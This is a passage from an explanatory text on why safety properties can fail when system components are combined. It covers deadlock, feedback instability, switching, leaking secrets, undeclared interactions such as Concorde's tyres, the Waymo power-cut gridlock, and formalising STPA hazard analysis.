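Suppose that engineers have overcome all these difficulties, every component honours its contract and the proof contains no mistake. A hazard can still escape in four ways:

1. **The property is not a trace property.** "At most one trip in a million ends in a collision" concerns the whole collection of possible trips, so the rules above do not apply to it directly. Some properties of this kind are lost when engineers combine or refine components that have them.

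2. **The interaction is not in the model.** If no contract mentions the electrical supply, the proof treats the steering motor and the brake actuators as independent, even though one can slow the other. The result is correct for the model and may be false for the car.

3. **The system requirement is missing or wrong.** The proof above shows that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle in front of it. It would remain valid for a car that also brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag, with a lorry close behind.

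4. **The environment changes in response to the system.** A contract allows its environment to react, provided that the reaction stays within the assumption. But drivers who come to trust automatic braking may start driving at 25 m/s where they used to drive at 20 m/s. At that speed the car needs about 70 m to stop, and the assumption of 22 m/s, which was true when the engineers wrote the proof, has become false because the car works so well.

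## Properties that are lost when components are combined

Suppose that the braking car's planner never commands braking and acceleration at the same moment, whatever its surroundings do. Nobody has to check this again after connecting the planner to the rest of the car. In the trace model of Incer and colleagues, connecting components can remove runs but never add any. If M1 satisfies a trace property P, then

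M1 ∥ M2 = M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ M1 ⊆ P.

The combined system therefore has every trace property that any of its components has. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby calls this kind of preservation composability and treats it as a general engineering goal.

The result applies only if the component has the property in every environment, so it does not cover a conclusion drawn from a few tests, such as that an AI agent cannot complete a harmful task alone. A conditional property still holds after composition, but only as a conditional. "If the report arrives at 60 m, full braking starts within 0.7 s" is true even in a car whose camera module never reports anything, so it does not establish that the car will brake.

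Other properties require certain runs to exist, and removing runs can destroy them.

### Components that wait for each other

A system is free of deadlock if every unfinished run can continue. Suppose that the planner sends a braking command only after the actuators report that they are ready, but the actuators, to save power, wake up and report only after they receive a command. Each runs without deadlock on a test rig that supplies the messages it expects. When engineers connect them, each waits for the other and the car never brakes.

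A proof about the car can miss this deadlock. The planner's runs have the form "ready, command, ready, command, ...", and the actuators' runs have the form "command, ready, command, ready, ...". No run has both forms, so the intersection of the two sets of runs is empty. The proof then succeeds because the empty set is a subset of every property, including "the car never touches the obstacle". The real car keeps moving while its components wait, so an adequate model has to include runs in which they do nothing. In such a model, the planner and the actuators resemble Filippidis and Murray's Alice and Bob, who keep their circular promises by never acting.

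One common safeguard is input totality, which means that a component can accept any input at any time. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) assumes it throughout. A supplier can check it for one component, and it prevents one component from refusing what another sends. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) instead requires of each pair that, if their runs have matched so far, the receiver can continue with whatever the other sends next.

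Neither condition prevents the planner and the actuators from waiting for each other forever, because each would accept a message that the other never sends. Engineers can prevent this by recording which component waits for which and making sure that the waits never form a circle. Here, the actuators could break the circle by reporting that they are ready whenever the car starts.

### Loops that amplify a signal

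Feedback can also stop a physical system from running indefinitely. In *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021) describe a component whose state x starts at 1 and changes at a rate equal to its input, and whose output is x². The component can run forever with a continuous input from outside. But if engineers feed its output back into its input, the state follows dx/dt = x², so x = 1/(1 − t). This grows without limit as t approaches 1, so no run of the loop lasts beyond t = 1.

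Two stable components can form an unstable loop when each one's output feeds the other. In one common sense, a component is stable if a bounded input always produces a bounded output. Its gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. Suppose an amplifier doubles a sound, and the room returns 80% of the loudspeaker's sound to the microphone. Both are stable, with gains of 2 and 0.8, but in the loop the sound grows by 60% on each round, from 1 to 1.6, 2.56 and 4.1, until the equipment howls at its maximum volume. A car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead also contains a loop, because the planner's commands change the car's speed, and the speed affects the next command.

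This is consistent with the result about trace properties. An ideal amplifier in the loop still satisfies "if the input stays bounded, so does the output", but its input no longer stays bounded.

The small-gain theorem shows that signals stay bounded if the product of the gains around the loop is below 1. If someone moves the microphone so that only 40% of the sound returns, the product is 0.8 and each echo is quieter than the last.

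Saoud and colleagues derive a version of the theorem from contracts. Suppose that a component's output is never more than γ times its largest input so far, plus a constant β. If it assumes an input of at most a, it can guarantee an output of at most γa + β. In a loop the output becomes the input, so the guarantee has to satisfy the assumption:

γa + β ≤ a

If γ is below 1, the smallest suitable a is β/(1 − γ), and the signal stays within this bound if it starts within it and varies continuously. For β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 5. For γ = 1.6, no positive a works, so an engineer trying to close the loop with such contracts would find that they are incompatible. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) extends the idea beyond bounded signals to properties such as recurrence, and uses it to certify that two connected stretches of freeway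 have only intermittent congestion.

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the components with gains of 2 and 0.8 respond instantly, and the returning signal is subtracted from an outside signal of 1, the first component's output y satisfies y = 2(1 − 0.8y), so it settles at about 0.77.

Passivity covers many loops like this one. A component is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received plus what it stored at the start. Let u1 and u2 be the inputs of two passive components and y1 and y2 their outputs, with u1 = −y2 and u2 = y1. The power flowing into the pair is

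u1y1 + u2y2 = −y2y1 + y1y2 = 0,

so their total stored energy cannot grow, however large their gains. An abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, an online community for research on systems that combine computers and machinery, describes a related method that sets no condition on the number or gains of the subsystems.

Delay can undo this protection. If the opposing signal in the example arrives one step late, each round multiplies the disturbance by −1.6 and the loop is unstable again. Two passive components that communicate over a slow network therefore need a new check.

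Saoud and colleagues also show that contracts can fail in a feedback loop even when their guarantees appear to satisfy their assumptions. Suppose a component's output starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the square root of its input. Its contract assumes that the input is always 0 and guarantees that the output is always 0. Feeding the output back as the input seems to satisfy the assumption, but the loop's output at time t could also be t²/4, because t²/4 grows at the rate t/2, which is the square root of t²/4.

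Saoud and colleagues exclude such runs by requiring at least one component in every loop to keep its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption has held, much like the extra step in sound circular rules. Delaying the component's output meets this requirement, although a delay can make another loop unstable. Systems without loops do not need to meet the requirement.

### Switching between stable modes

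Components can also take turns, as when a planner switches between gentle and firm braking. The control theorist Michael Branicky published an example in 1998 of how this can go wrong, and *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* uses a similar construction. Lecture slides from TU Delft give a version with two variables:

| When it applies | Rate of change of x1 | Rate of change of x2 |
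|---|---|---|
| x1x2 is negative | −x1 + 10x2 | −100x1 − x2 |
| x1x2 is positive | −x1 + 100x2 | −10x1 − x2 |

Under either rule alone, the point (x1, x2) spirals in towards the origin, and each full turn reduces its distance from the origin to 82% of what it was. One rule's spiral is tall and the other's is wide, so under each rule the distance roughly triples during some quarter-turns and falls during the others. The switching condition selects each rule exactly when that rule moves the point outwards. A point that starts at a distance of 1 is therefore about 3 away after a quarter-turn and 82 away after a full turn.

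Any pattern of switching is safe if a single measure of distance, called a common Lyapunov function, shrinks under both rules. These two rules do not have one, but engineers could instead make the system follow each rule for a minimum time before switching. In t seconds, either rule multiplies the distance by at most √10 × e⁻ᵗ, which is below 1 after 1.2 seconds.

A system with two variables is stable under arbitrary switching if it settles under every constant and every periodic switching pattern. But *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) presents a system with four variables that settles under every periodic pattern and is not stable under arbitrary switching.

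### Secrets that leak through a loop

Noninterference, a secrecy policy that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009, *Hyperproperties*). Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that can respond in more than one way. In McLean's version of this generalised noninterference, for any two runs there must be a third run with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. A public user therefore cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

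McCullough also showed that two components can each have this property while their combination lacks it. In McLean's retelling of the example, each component processes secret messages and sends one out for every one it receives. A public user can send the command "cancel", and a component with no secret message in progress may then reply "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. Neither component reveals secrets on its own, because silence is always possible and a reply shows only that the component has finished whatever it received.

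McCullough then connected the two components so that each passes its secret messages to the other and the first also forwards the cancel command. Any secret message that enters the system now circulates forever, so one of the components is always holding it. If the public user gets a reply from both, no secret message can have entered the system.

McLean calculated how much information this reveals. Suppose an idle component replies half the time. The public user then receives both replies in a quarter of attempts if there is no secret message, and never if there is one. A hostile program with access to the secret side could use this difference to leak about a sixth of a bit per attempt, even if neither component leaks anything on its own.

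In McLean's analysis, secrecy can be lost because composition removes runs, even though removing runs preserves trace properties. In a chain, the second component only has to accept what the first sends. In a feedback loop, the first must also accept what the second sends back. This excludes many more runs, possibly including the third run that secrecy requires.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are composed without feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) then proved that feedback between two components is the only connection that can break generalised noninterference, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for preserving it.

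Engineers can also require a stricter property that still holds when components are connected in a feedback loop. McLean's separability requires every secret history to be compatible with every public one, as if the two groups of users had separate machines. This is often too strict, because it forbids a log of public activity that only administrators can read, even though such a log reveals no secrets to the public. The "perfect security property" of Zakinthinos and Lee permits the log and still holds when components are combined.

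The form of noninterference that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce has the same problem. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two systems that each satisfy it can become insecure when they run in parallel, even if both get fair turns.

### Properties that compare runs

Secrecy cannot be a trace property. Three devices, each with a secret bit and a public lamp, show why. The first device's lamp is always off, the second's is always on, and the third's is on exactly when its secret bit is 1. Only the third leaks its secret, but each of its runs is also a run of one of the other two. The leaky device therefore satisfies every trace property that both secure devices satisfy. An ordinary contract is a pair of trace properties, so it cannot require secrecy either.

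Clarkson and Schneider call properties of this kind hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of systems, each of which is a set of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if it belongs to that set of systems.

Refining even a single component can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The program satisfies their policy because every output is possible whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement, since it only removes possible runs, but it violates the policy by revealing the secret.

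Some hyperproperties do survive the removal of runs, such as "any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs". Violating this rule takes a pair of runs that break it, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, also count robustness as a hyperproperty. If the camera module always gives similar reports for similar images, it keeps that property inside the car, because removing runs cannot create a pair of similar images with dissimilar reports.

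Limits on averages are lost more easily than limits on every run. Suppose the planner responds in 0.2 s in half of its runs and in 1.4 s in the other half. Its mean response time is 0.8 s, which meets a limit of 1 s. If the camera module triggers only the slow runs, the mean rises to 1.4 s and breaks the limit. Similarly, a car that collides on at most one trip in a million may exceed that rate with a navigation system that tends to choose streets full of parked vans. A deadline for every run, such as 0.7 s for full braking, avoids the problem because it is a trace property.

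According to Rushby, engineers can enforce any hyperproperty through a safety property, though this may rule out some good behaviour. For example, preventing a program from reading a secret stops it from leaking the secret, but also from using it harmlessly.

A more direct reply is to make contracts more expressive. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two trace properties with two sets of components, one of permitted environments and one of acceptable complete systems. A component implements the hypercontract if connecting it to any permitted environment gives an acceptable system. This form can express any hyperproperty, and the paper derives formulas for composing hypercontracts and for finding what a missing component must do.

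Hypercontracts overcome the objection that contracts cannot express secrecy. But composition still provides only what the connected components guarantee together, which in McCullough's example is weaker than generalised noninterference. The finite descriptions that make hypercontracts practical also work only for properties that still hold when runs are removed, which excludes generalised noninterference. For programs, *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives proof rules that can combine different kinds of hyperproperty, including ones that require certain runs to exist.

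### Physical harm and local checks

Deadlock and instability can injure people directly, because a car may fail to brake or may swing between braking and accelerating. Leaked information is mainly a security problem, but noninterference also matters for physical safety when engineers apply it in the other direction. McLean notes that a system may need to prevent low-level users from affecting or delaying what high-level users receive. In a car, the brakes could be high-level and the music player low-level, and it would be hazardous if the music player delayed a braking command.

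The restoring conditions differ in how much a supplier can check without seeing the rest of the system.

| Property | What a supplier can check alone | What someone must check for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of deadlock | The component accepts every input, and its list of what it waits for is complete | The waits form no circle |
| Bounded signals | The component's gain, or its passivity | The gains around each loop multiply to less than 1, or passive components oppose each other without delay |
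| Stability under switching | How fast each mode settles | The system stays in each mode long enough, or one measure shrinks in all modes |
| Generalised noninterference | The component has this property, or a stricter one that survives feedback | With only the basic property, whether there is feedback between components |
| Response time | The component meets a deadline in every run | The deadlines add up to an acceptable total |

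Most of the checks in the last column need only a few facts about each component and an accurate diagram of the connections. That diagram can be harder to draw than it looks because, as Rushby points out, control can flow both ways through a connection that carries data in only one direction. For example, if a camera module puts its reports in a queue and has to wait when the queue is full, a planner that is slow in reading from it can hold up the camera. A diagram of only the data flow would not show this loop.

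## Interactions that no interface declares

A diagram of a system's connections usually shows how the parts affect each other when they work, but broken parts can affect each other in other ways. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) illustrates this with Concorde's tyres. Their designers had to consider a mechanical interface between the wheels and the runway, and a thermal one, because hot tyres heat the inside of the aircraft once the undercarriage retracts. From these interfaces they could work out the requirements for the tyres, such as carrying the aircraft's weight, shedding water and withstanding long, fast take-off runs. But a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wings. Nobody had described an interface between tyres and fuel tanks, because neither affects the other in normal operation.

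The same tyre might pose no such danger on a different aircraft, so an engineer who examines only the tyre cannot find the hazard. This is a problem for modular certification, in which a regulator would accept the evidence about a component once and manufacturers would reuse the component in many aircraft. Rushby calls the tyre argument compelling and concludes that modular certification, "construed in its most general form, is infeasible".

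That is a large concession from a researcher who works on formal proof. It supports Leveson's premise that nobody can judge a component's contribution to a hazard without looking at the rest of the system. It also shows the flaw in the reply that facts about all the components together are enough. A model that included flying rubber and the strength of the tank wall would reveal the danger, but ordinary specifications of tyres and tanks include neither.

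### Contracts for parts that have failed

Rushby then looks for a narrower goal that engineers can reach. Aircraft traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer, which kept faults from spreading. Newer designs run many functions on shared computers. Under Rushby's approach, engineers would examine each function in a particular aircraft, because he considers it unworkable to certify control software apart from the machine it controls. For the other software on that aircraft, they would rely only on assumptions.

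His remedy starts with partitioning, which prevents a faulty program from harming others except through the data it sends or a job it does badly. An ordinary contract assumes that one program will not overwrite another's memory, monopolise the processor or flood the network. A failed program may do all of these, so something outside it must stop it. A separation kernel, a minimal layer of software beneath the programs, can confine each one to its own memory and share of processor time. Extra components on the network can limit when each computer transmits.

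The next step is to write contracts for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A thrust reverser, for example, may use data from the engine controller. Engineers can assume that the data are correct when proving that the reverser works normally, but to show that it's safe, they also have to consider what happens when the controller fails. The reverser therefore checks that the data are intact and recent, and does something safe if they are not. Engineers may still need to assume that the engine never goes out of control, but the engine controller's own certification has to establish that anyway.

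Finally, Rushby arranges the guarantees in levels to stop failures from cascading. Level 0 is normal behaviour, and higher numbers are worse. If a component's own faults are no worse than level *i*, and every component it interacts with delivers level *i* or better, then it must also deliver level *i* or better.

In the braking car, level 1 might cover a camera module that has gone blind but reports this immediately, and a planner that responds by warning the driver and limiting the speed. The rule excludes a planner that responds by restarting a computer it shares with the camera module. The restart would prevent the camera module from reporting even that it is blind, leaving the planner with less information than before.

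Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. For example, a slow planner can hold up the camera module if the module has to wait for space in a queue. In a safer design, each new report overwrites the old one, and every reader can check the report's age.

Partitioning works because programs on a computer affect each other mainly through a few shared resources, which engineers build and control. No similar set of channels limits what a piece of rubber can hit. A steel plate could protect a fuel tank, but someone must first anticipate that a fragment might strike it.

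### The hidden assumptions of a self-checking pair

In *Composing Safe Systems?*, Rushby divides unanticipated interactions into two kinds: those along an unexpected path, and those where a component behaves unexpectedly along a known path. Partitioning deals with unexpected paths. On known paths, engineers can add a monitor that shuts down a misbehaving component, though this only turns a malfunction into a loss of function. They can also search for the unstated assumptions that a design relies on.

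Rushby demonstrates such a search on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors receive copies of the same input and perform the same calculation, and a checker compares the results. If they differ, the pair shuts down and another part of the system takes over.

The obvious weakness is that both processors might produce the same wrong result. To find others, Rushby added an imaginary processor that never fails and used a model checker to search for cases in which the pair raises no alarm but gives a different result from the perfect processor. Whenever the tool found one, he added an assumption to exclude it and ran the tool again. With four assumptions, the tool could prove that the pair never gives a wrong result without raising an alarm.

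| How a wrong result gets past the checker | Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Both processors are faulty and agree on a wrong result | Improbable, because it takes two faults |
| One processor is faulty, the sound one receives a wrong input, and their results agree | Improbable, because it takes two faults |
| Two sound processors receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result | Avoidable if each processor also sends its input to the checker |
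| Both processors receive the same wrong input | Needs further consideration |

The last two cases need only one fault, in the part that copies the input. That part may be as simple as a solder joint, and a bad joint can weaken a signal so that one processor reads it as 1 and the other as 0.

The third case is easy to miss because engineers who model such a design usually replace the real calculation with a simple one, such as adding 1 to the input. Different inputs then always give different results, and the model does not show the problem. Rushby's tool left the calculation unspecified, so it had to allow for different inputs that give the same result.

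The search cannot show how likely the remaining cases are. If both processors share a power supply, for example, a single fault in it might corrupt both, and the first case would no longer be improbable. The engineers would learn from the model which assumption to worry about, but they would need to know the wiring to judge it.

### When braking tilts the camera

A hypothetical fault in the braking car shows what declaring an interaction can achieve. The planner's contract required full braking until the car stops. Suppose the engineers relax this requirement so that a false detection does not bring the car to a standstill. The planner now brakes only while the camera module reports an obstacle, and the camera module guarantees to keep reporting any obstacle in clear view. The proof still works, and the car should stop within 55.7 m.

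But hard braking pushes the nose of the car down, and the camera tilts with it. The supplier tested the camera module only on a level mount. One second into full braking, the neural network stops detecting a parked van for 0.5 s, and the planner releases the brakes.

| Phase | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s before full braking | 22 m/s | 15.4 m |
| First second of full braking | falls from 22 to 16 m/s | 19.0 m |
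| 0.5 s without detection | 16 m/s | 8.0 m |
| Braking to a standstill | falls from 16 m/s to 0 | 21.3 m |
| Total | | 63.7 m |

The van is 60 m away, so the car hits it at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), even if full braking resumes as soon as the camera module detects the van again.

Strictly speaking, the camera module broke its guarantee, because the van was in clear view. But the module's contract did not mention tilt, so neither the supplier's tests nor the carmaker's proof revealed the problem.

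Now suppose the engineers add the car's pitch, its forward or backward tilt, as a variable. The camera module assumes a pitch of at most 1°, but the contract for the car's body and suspension allows up to 2° under full braking. A contract check finds the fault immediately, because staying within 2° does not guarantee staying within 1°. This check is as mechanical as Pacti's comparison of speed commands.

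The engineers can then choose among three remedies. They could make the planner keep braking for at least 0.5 s after a report disappears, so that the car again stops within 55.7 m, though it would also brake longer for false alarms. They could train the network on tilted images until the module works at 2°. Or they could lower the speed limit to 21 m/s, at which the car would stop with about 1 m to spare despite the same loss of detection.

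An explicit model of the surroundings can therefore turn an emergent hazard into an ordinary mismatch between contracts. The difficult part is realising that the vehicle's pitch belongs in the model. The brakes affect the camera through the suspension, so tracing indirect control paths might help, but only if the analyst's diagram includes the suspension.

Published proofs often seem to leave assumptions about cameras and other sensors unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that combine computers with physical machinery. They labelled each assumption by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%, although safety was the most common kind of guarantee.

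These shares do not measure how many assumptions were missing, because a paper about a system without a camera need not state any assumptions about one. Li and colleagues also chose the papers for variety rather than at random, and some assumptions about perception may be hidden inside larger models. Still, they found perception assumptions less prominent behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees, though one would hope for the opposite.

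One paper in their survey does better by proving safety on the condition that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. If the car's camera module processes 20 images a second, its contract could allow 2 missed detections in any 20 consecutive images. The contract would then allow a brief gap in detection, but missing an object for half a second would mean 10 misses and violate it.

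### Functions that compete for the same brakes

A feature interaction occurs when one function of a system changes the behaviour of another. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for harmful interactions in a self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. The system's four functions were cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automatic emergency braking. All four could command the brakes and the throttle, and an integration component decided between conflicting commands.

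Cruise control may command a car to match the speed of the car ahead while emergency braking commands it to stop. A fixed order of priority does not always resolve such a conflict. If the car ahead accelerates through a traffic light that is about to turn red, the right choice depends on whether the following car can stop safely given its speed, the weather and the distance to the vehicle behind it.

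IEE's engineers had already written two alternative sets of rules for the conflicts they knew about. The researchers tested both in a detailed simulator, with a program that varied the positions and speeds of two cars and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign and the density of the fog. They counted a failure only if the complete system violated a safety requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone in the same scenario. This criterion excludes failures caused by functions that were faulty by themselves, so the result is direct evidence about interactions.

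The program ran 20 searches of 12 hours each for each set of rules, and found an average of 5.9 failures per search with one set and 7.2 with the other. A search that aimed only to exercise every branch of the integration component found an average of 0.4 and 1.8. That search reached every branch each time, so complete coverage of the code that resolves conflicts did not ensure that the code resolved them safely.

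The researchers showed IEE's experts four randomly selected failures. The experts had not known about any of them, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and found ways to change the rules to prevent them. They did not review the other failures, and a simulator cannot show how often such situations arise on real roads. The system was also at an early stage of development, when mistakes are expected. A follow-up, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, addresses how to repair such failures automatically.

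These failures all occurred on a declared path, since every command passed through the integration component, so they are examples of Rushby's unexpected behaviour on a known path. A contract for emergency braking could require that no other function override it while a collision is imminent, and engineers could check the integration rules against that contract. The engineers would still have to decide what emergency braking should do when a lorry is close behind.

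### Fault trees calculated from contracts

Rushby proposed abnormal contracts without building a tool for them. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, automated a simpler version. Their tool adds two true-or-false signals to a component's contract (A, G). The signal f_I is true if the environment fails to meet the assumption, and f_O is true if the component fails to meet the guarantee. The extended contract is

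(¬f_I → A, ¬f_O → G),

where → means "implies". Without failures, this is the original contract. The tool then calculates which combinations of failures lower down could break the guarantee of the whole system, and arranges them as a fault tree.

Bozzano and colleagues tried the method on the aircraft wheel brakes from ARP 4761, the example that Leveson's group had reanalysed with STPA. The aircraft has normal, alternate and emergency braking systems. The tool's analysis showed that braking fails if all three systems fail, or if the power supplies fail together with the emergency system. The tool could derive the second combination because the contracts for the normal and alternate systems both declare the assumption that the supplies work.

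The fault trees also exposed a weakness in an earlier set of contracts for the same brakes. Those contracts required each of two redundant control units either to command braking when the pilot pressed a pedal or to declare itself invalid. A unit that violated its contract did neither, so the tool identified each unit as a single point of failure. Bozzano and colleagues split the requirement into one contract for braking and another for declaring a fault, and the new tree closely matched the one in the standard. But the split treats failing to brake and failing to declare a fault as separate events. If the same damaged chip can cause both, the tool was right to identify each unit as a single point of failure.

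The contract method was also faster than analysing the whole system at once. It took 1.8 seconds instead of 582 on a version of the brakes with 29 possible faults, where 3,316 minimal combinations of faults could cause the loss of braking.

The tool has three limits that matter for safety. It treats a component as either meeting its whole contract or guaranteeing nothing, with no intermediate levels like Rushby's. The method does not yet handle circular dependencies between failures. Components can also interact only through ports that the designers declare, so the tool would miss an undeclared interaction such as one between a tyre and a fuel tank.

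### Assumptions about systems that do not exist yet

Suppliers often design components before anyone knows where customers will use them. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, illustrate this problem with a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles. If the software overestimates the fuel level, the driver may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control once the engine stops. A supplier of a general-purpose fuel estimator has to guess that accuracy will matter for this reason, so Graydon and Bate call the safety contracts of reusable components "guesses about what might be required".

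They also argue that a component can be unsafe even when its surroundings meet every written assumption, because developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on. For example, a component might briefly stop the processor from responding to other signals. Its designer may not think to mention this because it makes no difference in the first product, but in another product it delays a braking command.

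Graydon and Bate argue from examples rather than measurements, so they do not show how often unwritten assumptions cause harm, but their logic is convincing. They still recommend contracts for choosing components and for organising the evidence about a system. Some evidence remains valid in a new product, such as a review showing that a test plan covers the requirements. Engineers have to produce other evidence, including test results, again on the new hardware. They should also search each new system deliberately for violations of unwritten assumptions.

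### The San Francisco power cut

A shared resource can connect components that never exchange a signal. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some in front of emergency vehicles.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to cross. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and reports that they worked well in smaller power cuts.

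*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites figures that Waymo gave the state regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without having to be retrieved. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own staff or tow trucks and two by emergency workers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars.

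The backlog also affected people outside the cars. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to that line, and one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo car contributed to a 40-minute ambulance delay. SFMTA warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the dark traffic lights.

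Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The episode fits the pattern of a component interaction accident. Each car could follow its rules and ask for help when unsure, but every request made the other cars wait longer.

A contract for remote assistance could have expressed this. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that each assistant answers one request a minute. The centre can guarantee prompt answers only on the assumption that no more than 70 requests arrive per minute. If 829 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait almost 12 minutes. The assumption holds on a normal day because cars run into difficulties at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same difficulty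 at once.

To find this problem, someone would have to combine the contracts of the whole fleet and consider a day when most of the traffic lights are dark. Verifying a single car would not reveal it. Such a day was foreseeable, since Waymo had experienced smaller power cuts. But the fleet had grown since then, and Waymo acknowledges that it needed to adapt the requests to its current scale.

The cars also shared the road. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the company's methods treat every car as independent.

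Waymo's main remedy reduces the demand for assistance. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to ask for help (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This addresses the interaction that the power cut revealed, but such a message could not have cleared the heavy traffic that stranded dozens of Waymo cars after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some of those cars ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

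## From hazard analysis to formal models and contracts

Waymo could have written a contract for its remote assistance only after someone had thought of the power cut, and a carmaker can check a camera module's assumption about tilt only after someone has thought of tilt. If missing requirements are the main danger, the obvious repair is to derive requirements from a hazard analysis such as STPA and then verify that the design meets them. To do this, engineers have to turn an analyst's sentences into statements that a program can check.

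### The parts of an unsafe control action

Thomas and Leveson (2012), in *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems*, observed that analysts had been applying STPA ad hoc, and proposed a formal structure for it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, works the structure out on an automated train door. An unsafe control action has four parts:

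(S, T, CA, C)

S is the source (the controller), T is the type ("provided" or "not provided"), CA is the control action, and C is the context, which gives a value to each relevant variable. For example, "The door controller opens the doors while the train is moving" becomes (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving).

The example has three hazards: the doors close on a person, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency. The variables come from these hazards. They are the train's motion, its position, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. With two values each, they give 16 contexts, which a program can list. Engineers then mark the hazardous ones. In condensed form, Thomas's answers for the command to open the doors are:

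| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes | No, if passengers can move to the next carriage |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Only if too late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only if someone is in the doorway |

A fire on a moving train makes it dangerous both to open the doors and to keep them shut. Thomas gives a condition for finding such conflicts automatically. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) mean that hazard H results if controller S provides CA in context C, and let HNP mean the same for not providing it. Then, for any two hazards H1 and H2,

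HP(H1, S, CA, C) → ¬HNP(H2, S, CA, C).

Where this fails, no door controller can be safe. A program can detect the conflict but cannot resolve it. Thomas suggests letting passengers escape to a neighbouring carriage, which changes the train rather than the door controller.

The check compares only the answers engineers have entered. Suppose that, with no emergency, a train has stopped short of the platform and its doors are closing on a passenger. Opening the doors is hazardous because there is no platform, and under the first hazard, not opening them is hazardous too. But for a misaligned train with no emergency, Thomas's table lists not opening the doors as harmless whether or not anyone is in the doorway, so the program would find no conflict.

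The generated list contains every hazardous combination of the chosen variables, so Thomas describes the engineers' task as trimming, which means deleting the harmless combinations. But none of the three hazards involves which side of the train the platform is on, so "side" is not a variable, and no row of the table shows the doors opening onto the neighbouring track.

### Adding time

In *FSTPA-I* (2013), Asare, Lach and Stankovic objected that engineers still had to judge every context by hand. In their method, engineers specify the forbidden states and timings once, and a mechanical procedure works out which commands lead to them. Each event has the form (x, u, tmin, tmax), which means that command u must begin and finish between tmin and tmax after the system enters state x. For the braking car, an event could be (van reported and brakes off, full braking, 0, 0.7 s).

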